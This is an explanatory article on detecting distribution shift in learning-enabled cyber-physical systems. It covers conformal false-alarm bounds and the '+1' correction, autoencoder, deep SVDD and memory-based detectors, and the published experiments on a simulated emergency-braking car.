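# Statistical guarantees for detecting distribution shift in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

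## What does a false-alarm bound on a shift detector promise?

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software reads sensors and acts on the physical world, such as a car that brakes by itself, a drone, or an automatically controlled power grid. Engineers increasingly build these systems around learning-enabled components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training data, such as a perception network or a learned controller. A component that performs well on data resembling its training set can fail badly on other data. A shift detector is a separate program that monitors the component's input and raises an alarm when it no longer resembles the training data. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) describe the common use of such detectors as "detect and abstain", meaning that the network stops making decisions on the affected data after an alarm.

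A car that hands over control every few seconds is useless, so many published detectors come with a mathematical bound on how often they raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The bound rests on a short argument about ranks, which shows fairly precisely what the bound guarantees.

### A braking system in the rain

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an emergency-braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A camera delivers 20 frames per second. A neural network trained on 8,160 images uses each frame to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. A second network, trained by trial and error over 1,000 simulated episodes, uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force. The aim is to stop 1 to 3 metres short of a stationary car. In one ordinary run, the car starts 97.56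 metres away at 96.84 km/h and stops seven seconds later, 1.98 metres short of the stationary car.

The distance estimates are good under these conditions, with an average error of 0.56 metres on test images. But the simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images cover only 0 to 20. In a run where the setting passes 20 after two seconds, the error grows to almost 11 metres, several times the stopping margin, and the car hits the one in front. The simulated rain affects only the camera images, not the tyres or brakes, so the crash comes entirely from the learned component.

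### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generates data in operation and the one that generated the training and calibration data. Calibration data are examples that the designer keeps out of training. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the process behind the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that dataset shift concerns whole distributions, whereas out-of-distribution detection concerns a single input. For example, drizzle just above the training range is a shift, but it can produce many frames that look ordinary, and a single bizarre frame can appear on a normal day when there is no shift.

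The input x is a camera image, and the correct output y is the true distance to the car ahead. Their joint distribution is the distribution of x multiplied by the distribution of y given x, and either factor can change. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) gives night driving as an example of a change in the distribution of x, called covariate shift. A system trained on daylight images receives dark ones, but the darkness doesn't change the distance to the car ahead.

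The relation between image and distance can change too. When Cai and colleagues doubled the size of the lead car, a given width in the image corresponded to a greater distance, so the network placed the car much closer than it was. They also consider a shift in the distribution of correct outputs, as when traffic produces a different mix of distances than the training set contains.

Shifts also differ in speed. When a camera freezes, the data change abruptly from one frame to the next, whereas the rain setting in Cai and Koutsoukos's experiments rises by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. At the steepest slope, a run starting at 5 takes a second and a half to leave the training range. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), a study of warning systems for learned robotics, singles out gradual shifts as insidious because errors can stay hidden until they are too large for the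 rest of the system to compensate for.

### Testing a single frame

A detector first computes a nonconformity score, which is higher the more an input differs from the training data. For an image, one simple score is the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Another is the error a network makes when it compresses the image and then tries to rebuild it. Neither score is enough by itself to show that an input is unusual, because a rebuilding error of 40 could be typical for one network and unusually high for another. Designers have usually picked the cut-off by hand, as *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes of alarm thresholds in general.

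Statistical testing gives a principled way to set the cut-off. The null hypothesis is that the new frame comes from the same process as the reference data. The test turns the frame's score into a p-value between 0 and 1, which is small when the frame would be unusual under the null hypothesis. It raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a chosen threshold ε (epsilon). A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no shift, and a missed detection is a failure to raise one when there is. The power of the test is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a shift. Power depends on the shift, since heavy rain is easier to detect than light rain.

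Raising ε increases detection power but also causes more false alarms, a trade-off that Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, leave to the needs of the application. A false alarm can come from a rare but normal input rather than a flaw in the detector. In one run that Cai and Koutsoukos simulated, the rain stayed within the training range, but the p-values dipped as the car passed a speed-limit sign, which their network could not reconstruct accurately.

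### Where the bound comes from

The standard way to obtain the p-value goes by the name of inductive conformal anomaly detection. An earlier version rescored the whole data set each time a new example came in, which is far too slow for a camera. The inductive version does most of the work in advance:

1. Split the in-distribution data into a proper training set and a calibration set. For the braking system Cai and Koutsoukos used the 8,160 training images and collected another 2,040 for calibration.
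2. Build the score from the proper training set alone, and then leave it fixed.
3. Score the n calibration inputs and store the results.
4. In operation, score each new input and compare it with the stored scores.

The conformal p-value is the share of scores, counting the new one, that are at least as high as the new input's score:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

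The calibration inputs have to stay out of training because a network tends to fit its training examples better than new ones. If they were included, their scores would be too low, and new images would look anomalous by comparison.

The bound on false alarms needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example with two binary values, where the pairs 0,0 and 1,1 each have probability 1/8 and the pairs 0,1 and 1,0 each have probability 3/8. The values are dependent, since they tend to differ, but they are still exchangeable, since swapping them doesn't change the probabilities. Exchangeability is harder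 to justify for video, because consecutive frames resemble one another and come in a definite order.

Suppose then that there is no shift, and that the n calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable. One fixed function produces all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable as well. Suppose also that no two of them are equal. Put them in order from highest to lowest. Since no ordering of the inputs is more likely than any other, the new score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 places. If it lands in place k, then k − 1 calibration scores lie above it, and the formula gives p = k/(n + 1). The p-value therefore takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1 with the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The number of those values at or below ε is ε(n + 1), rounded down, and so

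probability of a false alarm = (ε(n + 1), rounded down) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The bound still holds when scores are tied, because the formula counts equal scores as "at least as high", which can only raise the p-value and make an alarm less likely. Laxhammar and Falkman instead weight the tied scores by a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the false-alarm rate exactly ε rather than at most ε.

With 99 calibration scores, the new score brings the total to 100, and p is its rank, counted from the highest, divided by 100. At ε = 0.05 the detector raises an alarm when the new score is among the five highest, which happens by chance in exactly 5 cases out of 100. At ε = 0.01 it raises an alarm only when the new score is higher than all 99 calibration scores. At ε = 0.001 it can never raise an alarm, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration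 scores.

This false-alarm rate is per frame, so at 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.05 means one false alarm per second on average. The same argument can cover a longer period if each scored example spans that period. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses complete robot runs as the calibration and test examples, so its bound limits the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run.

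The bound also applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets. The derivation treats both the calibration data and the new frame as random, but a manufacturer collects one calibration set and ships a detector that uses it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that the p-values can be systematically too small for a practitioner with an unlucky calibration set. The effect is not negligible for small sets. With 99 scores and ε = 0.05, a standard calculation on ordered samples gives a false-alarm rate that averages 5% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for the practitioner's own calibration set with a probability the user chooses, sometimes with reduced power.

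### The "+1" in the formula

Cai and Koutsoukos use a slightly different p-value, which leaves the new score out of both the count and the total. It is the fraction of the n calibration images that are at least as strange as the new one, meaning that their scores are at least as high. Cai and Koutsoukos still claim the usual bound, that the probability of a false alarm is at most ε for any choice of score.

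That claim is false for small thresholds. When the new score exceeds every calibration score, their p-value is exactly 0, which is below any positive threshold. With n calibration scores and no shift, this happens with probability 1/(n + 1) by the symmetry of ranks. For 100 calibration scores and a threshold of 0.001, the probability of a false alarm is 1/101, or about 0.0099, almost ten times the nominal level. At 20 camera frames per second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 5 seconds on average, instead of every 50 seconds as the designer had planned.

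The same problem arises in genetics. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives the exact error rate of tests that use the plain fraction. For m reference values and a threshold α, the rate is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. It never falls below 1/(m + 1), however strict the threshold. If 30,000 genes are each tested against 1,000 random reshufflings of the data, as in the paper's example, around 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no later correction for multiple testing can remove them. The plain fraction is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a score at least that high, but a threshold applied to it has to allow for its error, and the "+1" is exactly the allowance needed.

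The effect of the omission depends on the size of the calibration set. The per-frame false-alarm rates below are for a threshold of 0.001. The second and third rows use the sizes of the calibration sets that Cai and Koutsoukos collected for a learned steering controller and for the braking system.

| Calibration scores | With "+1" | Without "+1" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 127 | 0 | 0.0078 |
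| 2,040 | 0.00098 | 0.0015 |

The excess over ε is always less than 1/(n + 1), so it is negligible at a threshold of 0.05 with 2,040 scores. It becomes serious at the very low thresholds that a safety engineer is likely to want. These rates are for the single-frame rule to which Cai and Koutsoukos attach the bound; the detectors they tested combine several p-values before raising an alarm. The zeros in the table occur because one hundred scores cannot supply evidence at the level of one in a thousand, so the detector raises no alarm with the correct formula but does with the plain fraction.

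The correction is trivial to implement. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) includes it and derives the bound from it, while the 2022 paper by Cai and colleagues still uses the plain fraction. It is worth checking which version a published detector of this family uses before relying on it.

### Missed shifts

The derivation doesn't require the score to be good at detecting shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the corresponding guarantee for prediction with any score function, and add that the choice of score is the most important decision in practice. Two deliberately bad scores show why. If the score is a random number that ignores the image, the ranks are still symmetric, so the false-alarm bound holds, but the detector raises an alarm on about 5% of frames at ε = 0.05 in both sunshine and heavy rain. If the score is always 7, all scores tie, p is always 1, and the detector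 never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is zero and satisfies the bound.

Real detectors can fail in a similar way on particular shifts. Kaur and colleagues simulated a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same image. They tested two earlier detectors that they credit with false-alarm guarantees, one of them from Cai and Koutsoukos, and both performed poorly. Those detectors score frames one at a time, but each frame is a normal picture of a road, and the fault appears only in the sequence.

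No test that uses only inputs can detect a change in the relation between x and y if the distribution of x stays the same. The p-values then have the same distribution as before, so the probability of an alarm on a given frame is still at most ε. For example, worn brake pads change the force that the controller should command at a given distance and speed before any camera image looks different. The double-size car was detectable because it also changed the images.

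The probability that a given alarm is false also depends on how common shifts are, so it is not ε. Suppose one frame in a thousand is out-of-distribution, the detector catches 90% of those, and its false-alarm rate is 0.01 per frame. Then 1,000 frames produce an expected 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false even though the bound holds. Limiting the expected share of alarms that are false takes a further step, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for multiple tests. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure limits that share when applied to conformal p-values from independent test inputs. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses the same method to check claims that software agents make to one another in electricity networks.

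Missed detections are harder to bound than false alarms because "shift" covers every situation except one. When there is no shift, the symmetry of ranks determines how the p-value behaves, but under a shift nothing determines it without further assumptions. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) gives high-probability guarantees on both kinds of error by assuming known linear dynamics, noise whose extreme values are suitably rare, and a restricted class of attackers. No comparable model describes how rain will change a camera's images. The designer of the braking system can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate in advance but has to measure the power separately for each kind of shift.

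## How does a test based on learned features work?

The bound on false alarms holds for any score that the designer fixes in advance, so the designer can choose a score based on its power and speed. The most obvious score for camera images, the distance to the nearest neighbours in the training set, is too slow because it requires comparing each frame with every training image. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reports the time this score took for the braking system. With 8,160 training images of 224 by 224 pixels, scoring one frame took about two seconds, while the camera delivers a new frame every 50 milliseconds.

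One remedy is to store far fewer examples. Another is to train a neural network on the images and compute each new image's score from the network's output, so the car has to store only the network and the calibration scores. In their 2020 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos tried two kinds of network, a variational autoencoder and a deep support vector data description network. Several later detectors build on the autoencoder.

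### Rebuilding an image from its compressed form

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. In the braking system, an image consists of about 150,000 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and the latent space, which holds the compressed versions, has 1,024 dimensions. The compression loses most of the detail, and training determines which details are kept.

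For each latent dimension the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a normal distribution. To rebuild the image, the program draws a random value from each distribution and passes the values to the decoder. Training adjusts both networks to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + KL divergence of the latent distribution from the prior

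The reconstruction error measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The prior is a fixed reference distribution, usually the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For a single latent dimension the divergence is

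KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 1 has a divergence of 2, and one with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 has a divergence of about 1.8.

The two parts of the loss conflict. If the encoder produced μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the divergence would be zero, but the decoder would receive only noise and could not reconstruct the image. A dimension needs a mean away from 0 or a small standard deviation to carry information about the image, and either raises the divergence. Training therefore keeps a feature of the images only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the divergence. This favours features that are common in the training set and affect many pixels.

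Cai and Koutsoukos use the reconstruction error as the nonconformity score. This is the squared difference between the original image and the version rebuilt from its latent representation, summed over all pixels. A network trained on dry roads and light rain should rebuild such scenes well and heavy rain badly. The example images in the 2022 article fit this expectation, as the rebuilt versions reproduce details such as the rain on the ground poorly.

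For each camera frame, the detector draws N sets of latent values, each of which yields a rebuilt image, a score and a p-value. It combines the p-values into a single martingale value, which is large when many of them are small. At every frame, a running sum called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") adds the logarithm of this value and subtracts a constant δ, but never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold τ. The N p-values all come from one frame and are not independent, as the 2022 article acknowledges, so the single-frame bound does not automatically carry over to these alarms.

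### Scores from the latent space

A designer can also compute the score from the latent distribution, so the car doesn't need to run the decoder. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2020) does this with a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose loss multiplies the KL divergence by a constant β, usually above 1. A larger β increases the penalty for encoding information in the latent dimensions, so training concentrates the information in fewer of them. Ideally, each of these dimensions then varies with only one feature of the scene, such as the lighting. This is called disentanglement.

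Sundar and colleagues worked with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. To detect a change in the time of day, they trained a beta-VAE on 1,000 daytime images. They then computed the average KL divergence in each latent dimension, once for the training images and once for a validation set with both day and night images, and kept the dimension with the largest gap:

gap = | average KL over training images − average KL over validation images |

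This procedure selected the sixth of 30 dimensions. The detector flags an image as out-of-distribution if its divergence in that dimension exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 4.0, it flagged 95% of 100 night images and 1% of 100 new daytime images. A similar detector for dense traffic flagged 74% of the shifted images and 10% of the ordinary ones.

The 1% is suspiciously low. Sundar and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of the training scores, so a quarter of the training images lie above it. New daytime images from the same mix of scenes should exceed it about a quarter of the time. Only 1% did, which suggests that the test images were not a typical sample. If so, the 1% is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on the road. Sundar and colleagues also used the night images to help choose both the dimension and the threshold, so the 95% measures power against a shift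 of which the designer already had examples.

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the single dimension by an average over L selected ones:

score = (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_L) / L

They computed conformal p-values from this score and again applied a martingale and CUSUM. To select the dimensions, they grouped their simulated training scenes into one set in which mainly the rain varied and another in which mainly the brightness varied. For each dimension, they averaged the change in divergence between successive images over each scene. The detector used the dimensions whose averages differed most from scene to scene, five of 30 in total. The top dimension in each set also served as a separate indicator for rain or brightness.

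For a network with β = 1, which is an ordinary variational autoencoder, using five selected dimensions instead of all 30 raised the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one percentage, from 86% to 96%. It also cut the computing time per frame on a single processor core from 379 to 75 milliseconds, just within the 77 milliseconds between frames. The best setting, β = 1.4, added only one point to the F1 score but raised performance on the weaker of the two features, rain or brightness, from 63% to 96%.

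Ramakrishna and colleagues chose β by maximising the mutual information gap, which measures how much more informative about a feature the best latent dimension is than the second best. The gap would be 1 if one dimension determined the feature and the others carried no information about it. Their best network reached 0.0018. By this measure the latent space was almost completely entangled, so the good results in simulation are not evidence that the dimensions had separated cleanly. The indicators nevertheless worked in the tested scenes. When the car drove on a road missing from the training set, the main detector raised an alarm, while the indicators for rain and brightness correctly stayed below their thresholds.

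A KL score can miss unfamiliar images because it measures distance from the prior rather than from the training images. A dimension that carries a lot of information has a high divergence even for ordinary inputs. If the encoder assigns μ = 0 and σ = 1 to an unfamiliar image, the divergence is zero, the lowest possible value. The conformal p-value is then 1, and the image looks more ordinary than any calibration image.

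### Distance to a centre

Training an autoencoder optimises the rebuilding of images, and detection is a by-product. Deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD, trains a network for detection directly. The network φ maps each image to a point in a feature space, and training pulls the points for the training images towards a fixed centre c. The loss is the average squared distance to the centre, plus a penalty on large network weights:

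loss = average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² + weight penalty

The score of a new image x is its squared distance from the centre c, ‖φ(x) − c‖². Images like those in the training set should land near the centre and unfamiliar ones far from it.

A network can minimise the loss by mapping every image to c, but its score is then the same for heavy rain as for sunshine, so the detector never raises an alarm. To prevent this, the designer removes the constant offsets (bias terms) from the network's layers and avoids activation functions with a bounded range, since either could let the network produce c regardless of the input. The centre c is the average position to which the network maps the training images before this training begins. Cai and Koutsoukos first trained an ordinary autoencoder and used its weights to initialise the deep SVDD network.

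Deep SVDD has no decoder and produces only one score per frame. The detector therefore combines the p-values from a sliding window of the last N frames into a martingale and raises an alarm when its value exceeds a threshold.

### The experiment with increasing rain

Cai and Koutsoukos compared the two networks on 200 simulated runs of the braking system. They trained both networks on the distance estimator's 8,160 training images and used its 2,040 calibration images for the p-values. Each run starts with a rain setting between 0 and 10. After 10 to 30 frames, the setting begins to rise at a steady rate that differs from run to run, and it levels off between frames 90 and 110. It stays within the training range of 0 to 20 in 108 runs and exceeds 20 in the other 92. The simulation stops at the first alarm, and the delay is the number of frames since the setting passed 20.

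Both detectors caught all 92 shifted runs. Each row of the table gives results for two alarm settings. N is the number of rebuilt images per frame for the autoencoder and the window length for deep SVDD.

| Score | N | False alarms in 108 runs | Average delay (frames) | Median time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 5 | 2 and 0 | 17.9 and 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| Reconstruction error | 10 | 0 and 0 | 18.7 and 19.3 | 37.4 ms |
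| Reconstruction error | 20 | 2 and 0 | 17.6 and 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 2 and 1 | 15.1 and 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 1 and 0 | 14.4 and 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 1 and 0 | 12.0 and 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

The delays of 12 to 21 frames correspond to 0.6 to 1 second. Deep SVDD usually raised an alarm sooner and always took far less computing time, since it needs only one pass through one network. The paper describes all the computing times as much shorter than the 50 milliseconds between frames, but the autoencoder with N = 20 takes 75 milliseconds, and still takes about 65 in the 2022 article. Both sets of measurements were made on a single RTX 2080 graphics card, and newer hardware would probably bring the time under 50 milliseconds.

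The false-alarm counts are measurements, with no proven bound on false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm settings with a "simple search" for an average delay below 25 frames, rather than deriving them from a false-alarm level ε. According to the 2022 article, the search also required fewer than two false alarms, although four of the results it lists show exactly two. Neither article describes separate runs for the search and the evaluation. If both used the same 200 runs, the counts make the detector look better than it would on new runs.

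Even without that problem, 108 short runs can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in 108 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is 2.7% per run. A run lasts about seven seconds, so the result is compatible with about one false alarm every four minutes.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) also show how much accumulating values over frames helps. For the autoencoder, the martingale values of ordinary and shifted frames overlap by about 32%, which would lead to many false alarms if each frame were judged on its own. Adding CUSUM reduced the overlap to almost zero. When they tuned the settings for no false alarms, the detectors missed between 0 and 2 of the 92 shifted runs.

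They also tested the detectors on real recordings from Ford's research cars. They trained the networks on a single cloudy drive along motorways, overpasses and bridges, and took the shifted runs from a sunny residential area. In 50 ordinary and 50 shifted runs, the detectors raised no false alarms and missed at most one shift. Average detection delays were 10 to 14 frames, or 1.4 to 2 seconds at this camera's slower rate. This test was easier than the rain test because the weather and the type of road changed suddenly and together.

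In another simulation, the detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs in which an attacker had painted lines on the road to mislead a learned steering controller. Neither article reports how many false alarms occurred on unpainted roads with this controller, so this result alone doesn't show whether the detectors can distinguish painted roads from unpainted ones.

### Taking the prediction into account

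These scores depend only on the camera image, not on the distance that the learned component estimates from it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines the distance estimator and the detector in one network. The prior depends on the estimated distance, rather than being the same for all images as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, so images of a car 10 metres away and of a car 40 metres away have different reference distributions. A third term in the loss measures the error of the distance estimate, and the estimator and detector are trained together.

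The network is designed to catch manipulated images. In the simulation, an attacker changes each pixel slightly so that the estimated distance to a stationary car moves towards 100 metres, even when the car is right in front. The image hardly changes but the output changes a lot, so a detector that takes the output into account looked promising. It reportedly caught the manipulated images after a short delay.

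Cai and colleagues tested the same network in 2021 on shifts not caused by an attacker. It made no errors on 50 ordinary runs and 50 runs with rain settings between 30 and 100, far outside the training range. When they left all distances between 15 and 45 metres out of the training set and tested on runs that included them, the detector missed 11 to 14 of 50 runs, depending on the setting. They concede that including the output did not significantly improve on methods that use only the input.

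The design helps explain this. The score is still the reconstruction error, and as the loss is written, the encoder computes the latent distribution from the image alone. The estimated distance is used to train the network, but not to compute the basic score in operation.

In their 2022 follow-up, Cai and colleagues extended the approach to classification and found a clearer benefit. They trained on images of six handwritten digits and treated the other four as out-of-distribution. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, they used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. The plain variational autoencoder reached 0.723, and the version trained with class labels reached 0.878. Both reached 1.000 for digits on coloured backgrounds,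 so the labels made no difference when the shift was already obvious in the image.

### Scoring a stretch of time

CODiT, the detector by Kaur and colleagues, scores a window of consecutive readings, since scores for single frames cannot reveal a frozen camera. During training, a program applies a randomly chosen temporal transformation to each window, such as playing it backwards, and a neural network learns to recognise which transformation was applied. In operation, the program also applies random transformations to new windows, and the score is the network's error in identifying them.

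The detector relies on the assumption that the network recognises the transformations reliably only in data that resemble the training data. In normal driving, objects ahead grow larger as the car approaches, so a window of frames played in reverse looks different from an ordinary one. If the camera freezes, reversing the window changes nothing, so no network can tell the two versions apart and the error rises, even though each frame resembles the training data.

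CODiT computes several p-values for a window and combines them using Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the n p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The detector uses this distribution to compute one p-value for the whole window, so the false-alarm rate is per window.

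### What a learned representation leaves out

All these scores depend on what the network has retained. If an encoder maps two images to the same latent distribution, a latent score can't distinguish them, even if one shows a pedestrian and the other an empty road. The reconstruction error can in principle distinguish them, because it compares the rebuilt image with the original, but a small object adds little to a sum over all pixels. In an image of the size used for the braking system, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. If the decoder replaces the pedestrian with plausible road, the total error may hardly rise.

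Sundar and colleagues had this problem with pedestrians, which none of their networks could rebuild. When the background varied a lot, information about it filled all the latent variables, and increasing their number to 100 did not help. Their pedestrian detector nevertheless flagged 100% of the shifted images and none of the ordinary ones. But it was tested on the same images as the traffic detector. The shifted images had both heavy traffic and pedestrians, and the ordinary ones had neither, so the perfect result could have come entirely from the traffic.

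Ramakrishna and colleagues had some success with a similar problem in nuImages, a related collection of real images. They trained on scenes with both traffic and pedestrians and tested on a scene that had only one or the other in each image. The detector flagged 65 of 70 images, missing the first five while its window was still filling. However, they tested only one short scene, and they report that trees, shadows and reflections also affect the information in the latent space.

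A network can also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs too well. The loss doesn't penalise this, because training never includes such inputs. Cai and colleagues trained a network to identify gearbox faults from vibration measurements under a light load, then increased the load. The fault classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%, a failure that a shift detector should catch. But the AUROC of the reconstruction error was only 0.58, barely better than chance.

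One option is to use a different score from the same network. For the gearbox, the distance in latent space to the centre of the predicted class reached an AUROC of 0.70, which is better, but many shifted readings still look ordinary. On the unseen digits, this distance did slightly worse than the reconstruction error, at 0.870 against 0.878. A variant of the autoencoder designed for better reconstruction lowered the distance's AUROC on those digits to 0.805, so improving the decoder can make a latent score worse.

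Another approach is to weight each pixel's reconstruction error by the pixel's influence on the learned component's output. These weights form a saliency map, which can be computed with existing methods for explaining what a network's output depends on. An error in reconstructing a roadside sign then counts for little if the sign doesn't affect the distance estimate, while an error around the car ahead counts for more. In the 2021 study by Cai and colleagues, weighting reduced the misses for distances left out of training from 11–14 to 2–3 out of 50. With the same alarm settings, false alarms in ordinary runs rose from 0 to 3 or 4 out of 50. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the detector raising alarms more readily, and a higher threshold would reverse some of it.

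In the rain experiment, weighting instead reduced sensitivity, and the autoencoder's average delay grew by about 4 frames, to between 21 and 24. Cai and Koutsoukos consider this reasonable, since rain just above the training range hardly affects the distance estimate. But the saliency map comes from the same learned component that the detector is supposed to monitor. If that component misses a pedestrian, the pixels showing the pedestrian have little influence on its output and receive little weight, so the detector is likely to miss the pedestrian too.

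## How does a test based on stored examples work?

A nearest-neighbour score is fast enough to keep up with a camera if the detector stores only a small, well-chosen set of training images. It can also help explain an alarm, whereas it is hard to tell from a neural network's score what was unusual about a frame. *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) calls these stored images memories. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) adds conformal p-values and a bound on false alarms to the method.

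### Choosing the memories

A memory stands for the training images near it. The designer chooses a distance d, and a program then builds the set:

1. Pick a training image at random and make it a memory.
2. Set aside all training images closer to it than d. Pick the next memory at random from the images that remain, and continue until none remain.
3. Replace a randomly chosen memory with a training image that is not yet a memory. Keep the swap if it lowers the total distance, which is the sum, over all training images, of the distance to the nearest memory.
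4. After a fixed number of attempted swaps, start again from a new random set. Keep the best set found overall.

After step 2, every training image lies within d of a memory. The number of memories follows from d and from how varied the images are, so the designer doesn't choose it.

The swaps are a way of looking for medoids with relatively little computation. The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. It is always a real example, whereas the average of two road scenes is a blend that no camera recorded. An exhaustive search for the best medoids would take far too long. With 2,000 images and 141 memories, there are about 260,000 possible single swaps, and computing the total distance from scratch for one swap takes 282,000 image comparisons.

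Lowering the total distance can undo the coverage that step 2 achieved. Suppose five training points lie at 0, 2, 3.9, 4 and 4.1 on a line, with d = 2.5. If the program picks the point at 2 first, this one memory covers all five points, and the total distance is 8. Swapping it for the point at 4 lowers the total to 6.2 but leaves the point at 0 without a memory within 2.5. The published procedure doesn't check for this, so a rare kind of training image can be poorly represented, and new frames of that kind then get high scores. The false-alarm bound still holds, because calibration frames of the same kind get high scores too, but the alarms will tend to occur on rare, harmless scenes.

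### A distance between images

The program needs a number for how far apart two images are. The mean squared difference between pixels is a poor guide to how different two images look to a person, so Yang and colleagues started from the structural similarity index (SSIM), which researchers in image processing use to predict how people judge image quality. It compares two images patch by patch. For patches x and y with mean brightness x̄ and ȳ, variances s_x² and s_y², and covariance s_xy,

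S₁ = (2x̄ȳ + c₁) / (x̄² + ȳ² + c₁)

S₂ = (2s_xy + c₂) / (s_x² + s_y² + c₂)

SSIM = S₁ × S₂

S₁ compares the brightness of the patches, and S₂ compares their contrast and pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fractions stable for dark or featureless patches. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1. The SSIM for a whole image is the average over its patches.

The quantity 1 − SSIM is not a true distance because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Three plain grey patches with brightness 50, 100 and 200 are a counterexample. They have no pattern, so S₂ is 1, and if we neglect c₁, 1 − SSIM equals (x̄ − ȳ)² / (x̄² + ȳ²). This gives 0.2 between 50 and 100, 0.2 between 100 and 200, and 0.53 between 50 and 200. The route through the middle patch therefore has length 0.4, which is shorter than the direct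 route of 0.53.

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2011), in *A Class of Image Metrics Based on the Structural Similarity Quality Index*, fixed this by keeping the two parts separate and taking a square root:

D = √((1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂))

For the grey patches the distances become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.73, so the detour (0.89) is now longer than the direct route (0.73). Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, completed the proof that distances of this kind always satisfy the triangle inequality. Averaging D over the patches of an image preserves this property. They also compared the modified index with the original on 1,700 distorted images. The two had a correlation of 0.967 and differed most when a distortion changed the average brightness. That difference might matter for judging picture quality, but a detector only needs a consistent distance.

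### Scoring a new frame

The score of a new frame is its distance to the nearest memory. Finding that memory could take 141 comparisons, but the triangle inequality lets the program skip some of them. The program computes the distances between all 9,870 pairs of memories in advance. Suppose a new frame is 0.15 away from memory A, and memory B is 0.60 away from A. Then B must be at least 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 away from the frame, so it can't be the nearest memory, and the program doesn't need to compare it with the frame. A memory only 0.25 away from A could be as close as 0.10 to the frame, so the program has to check it.

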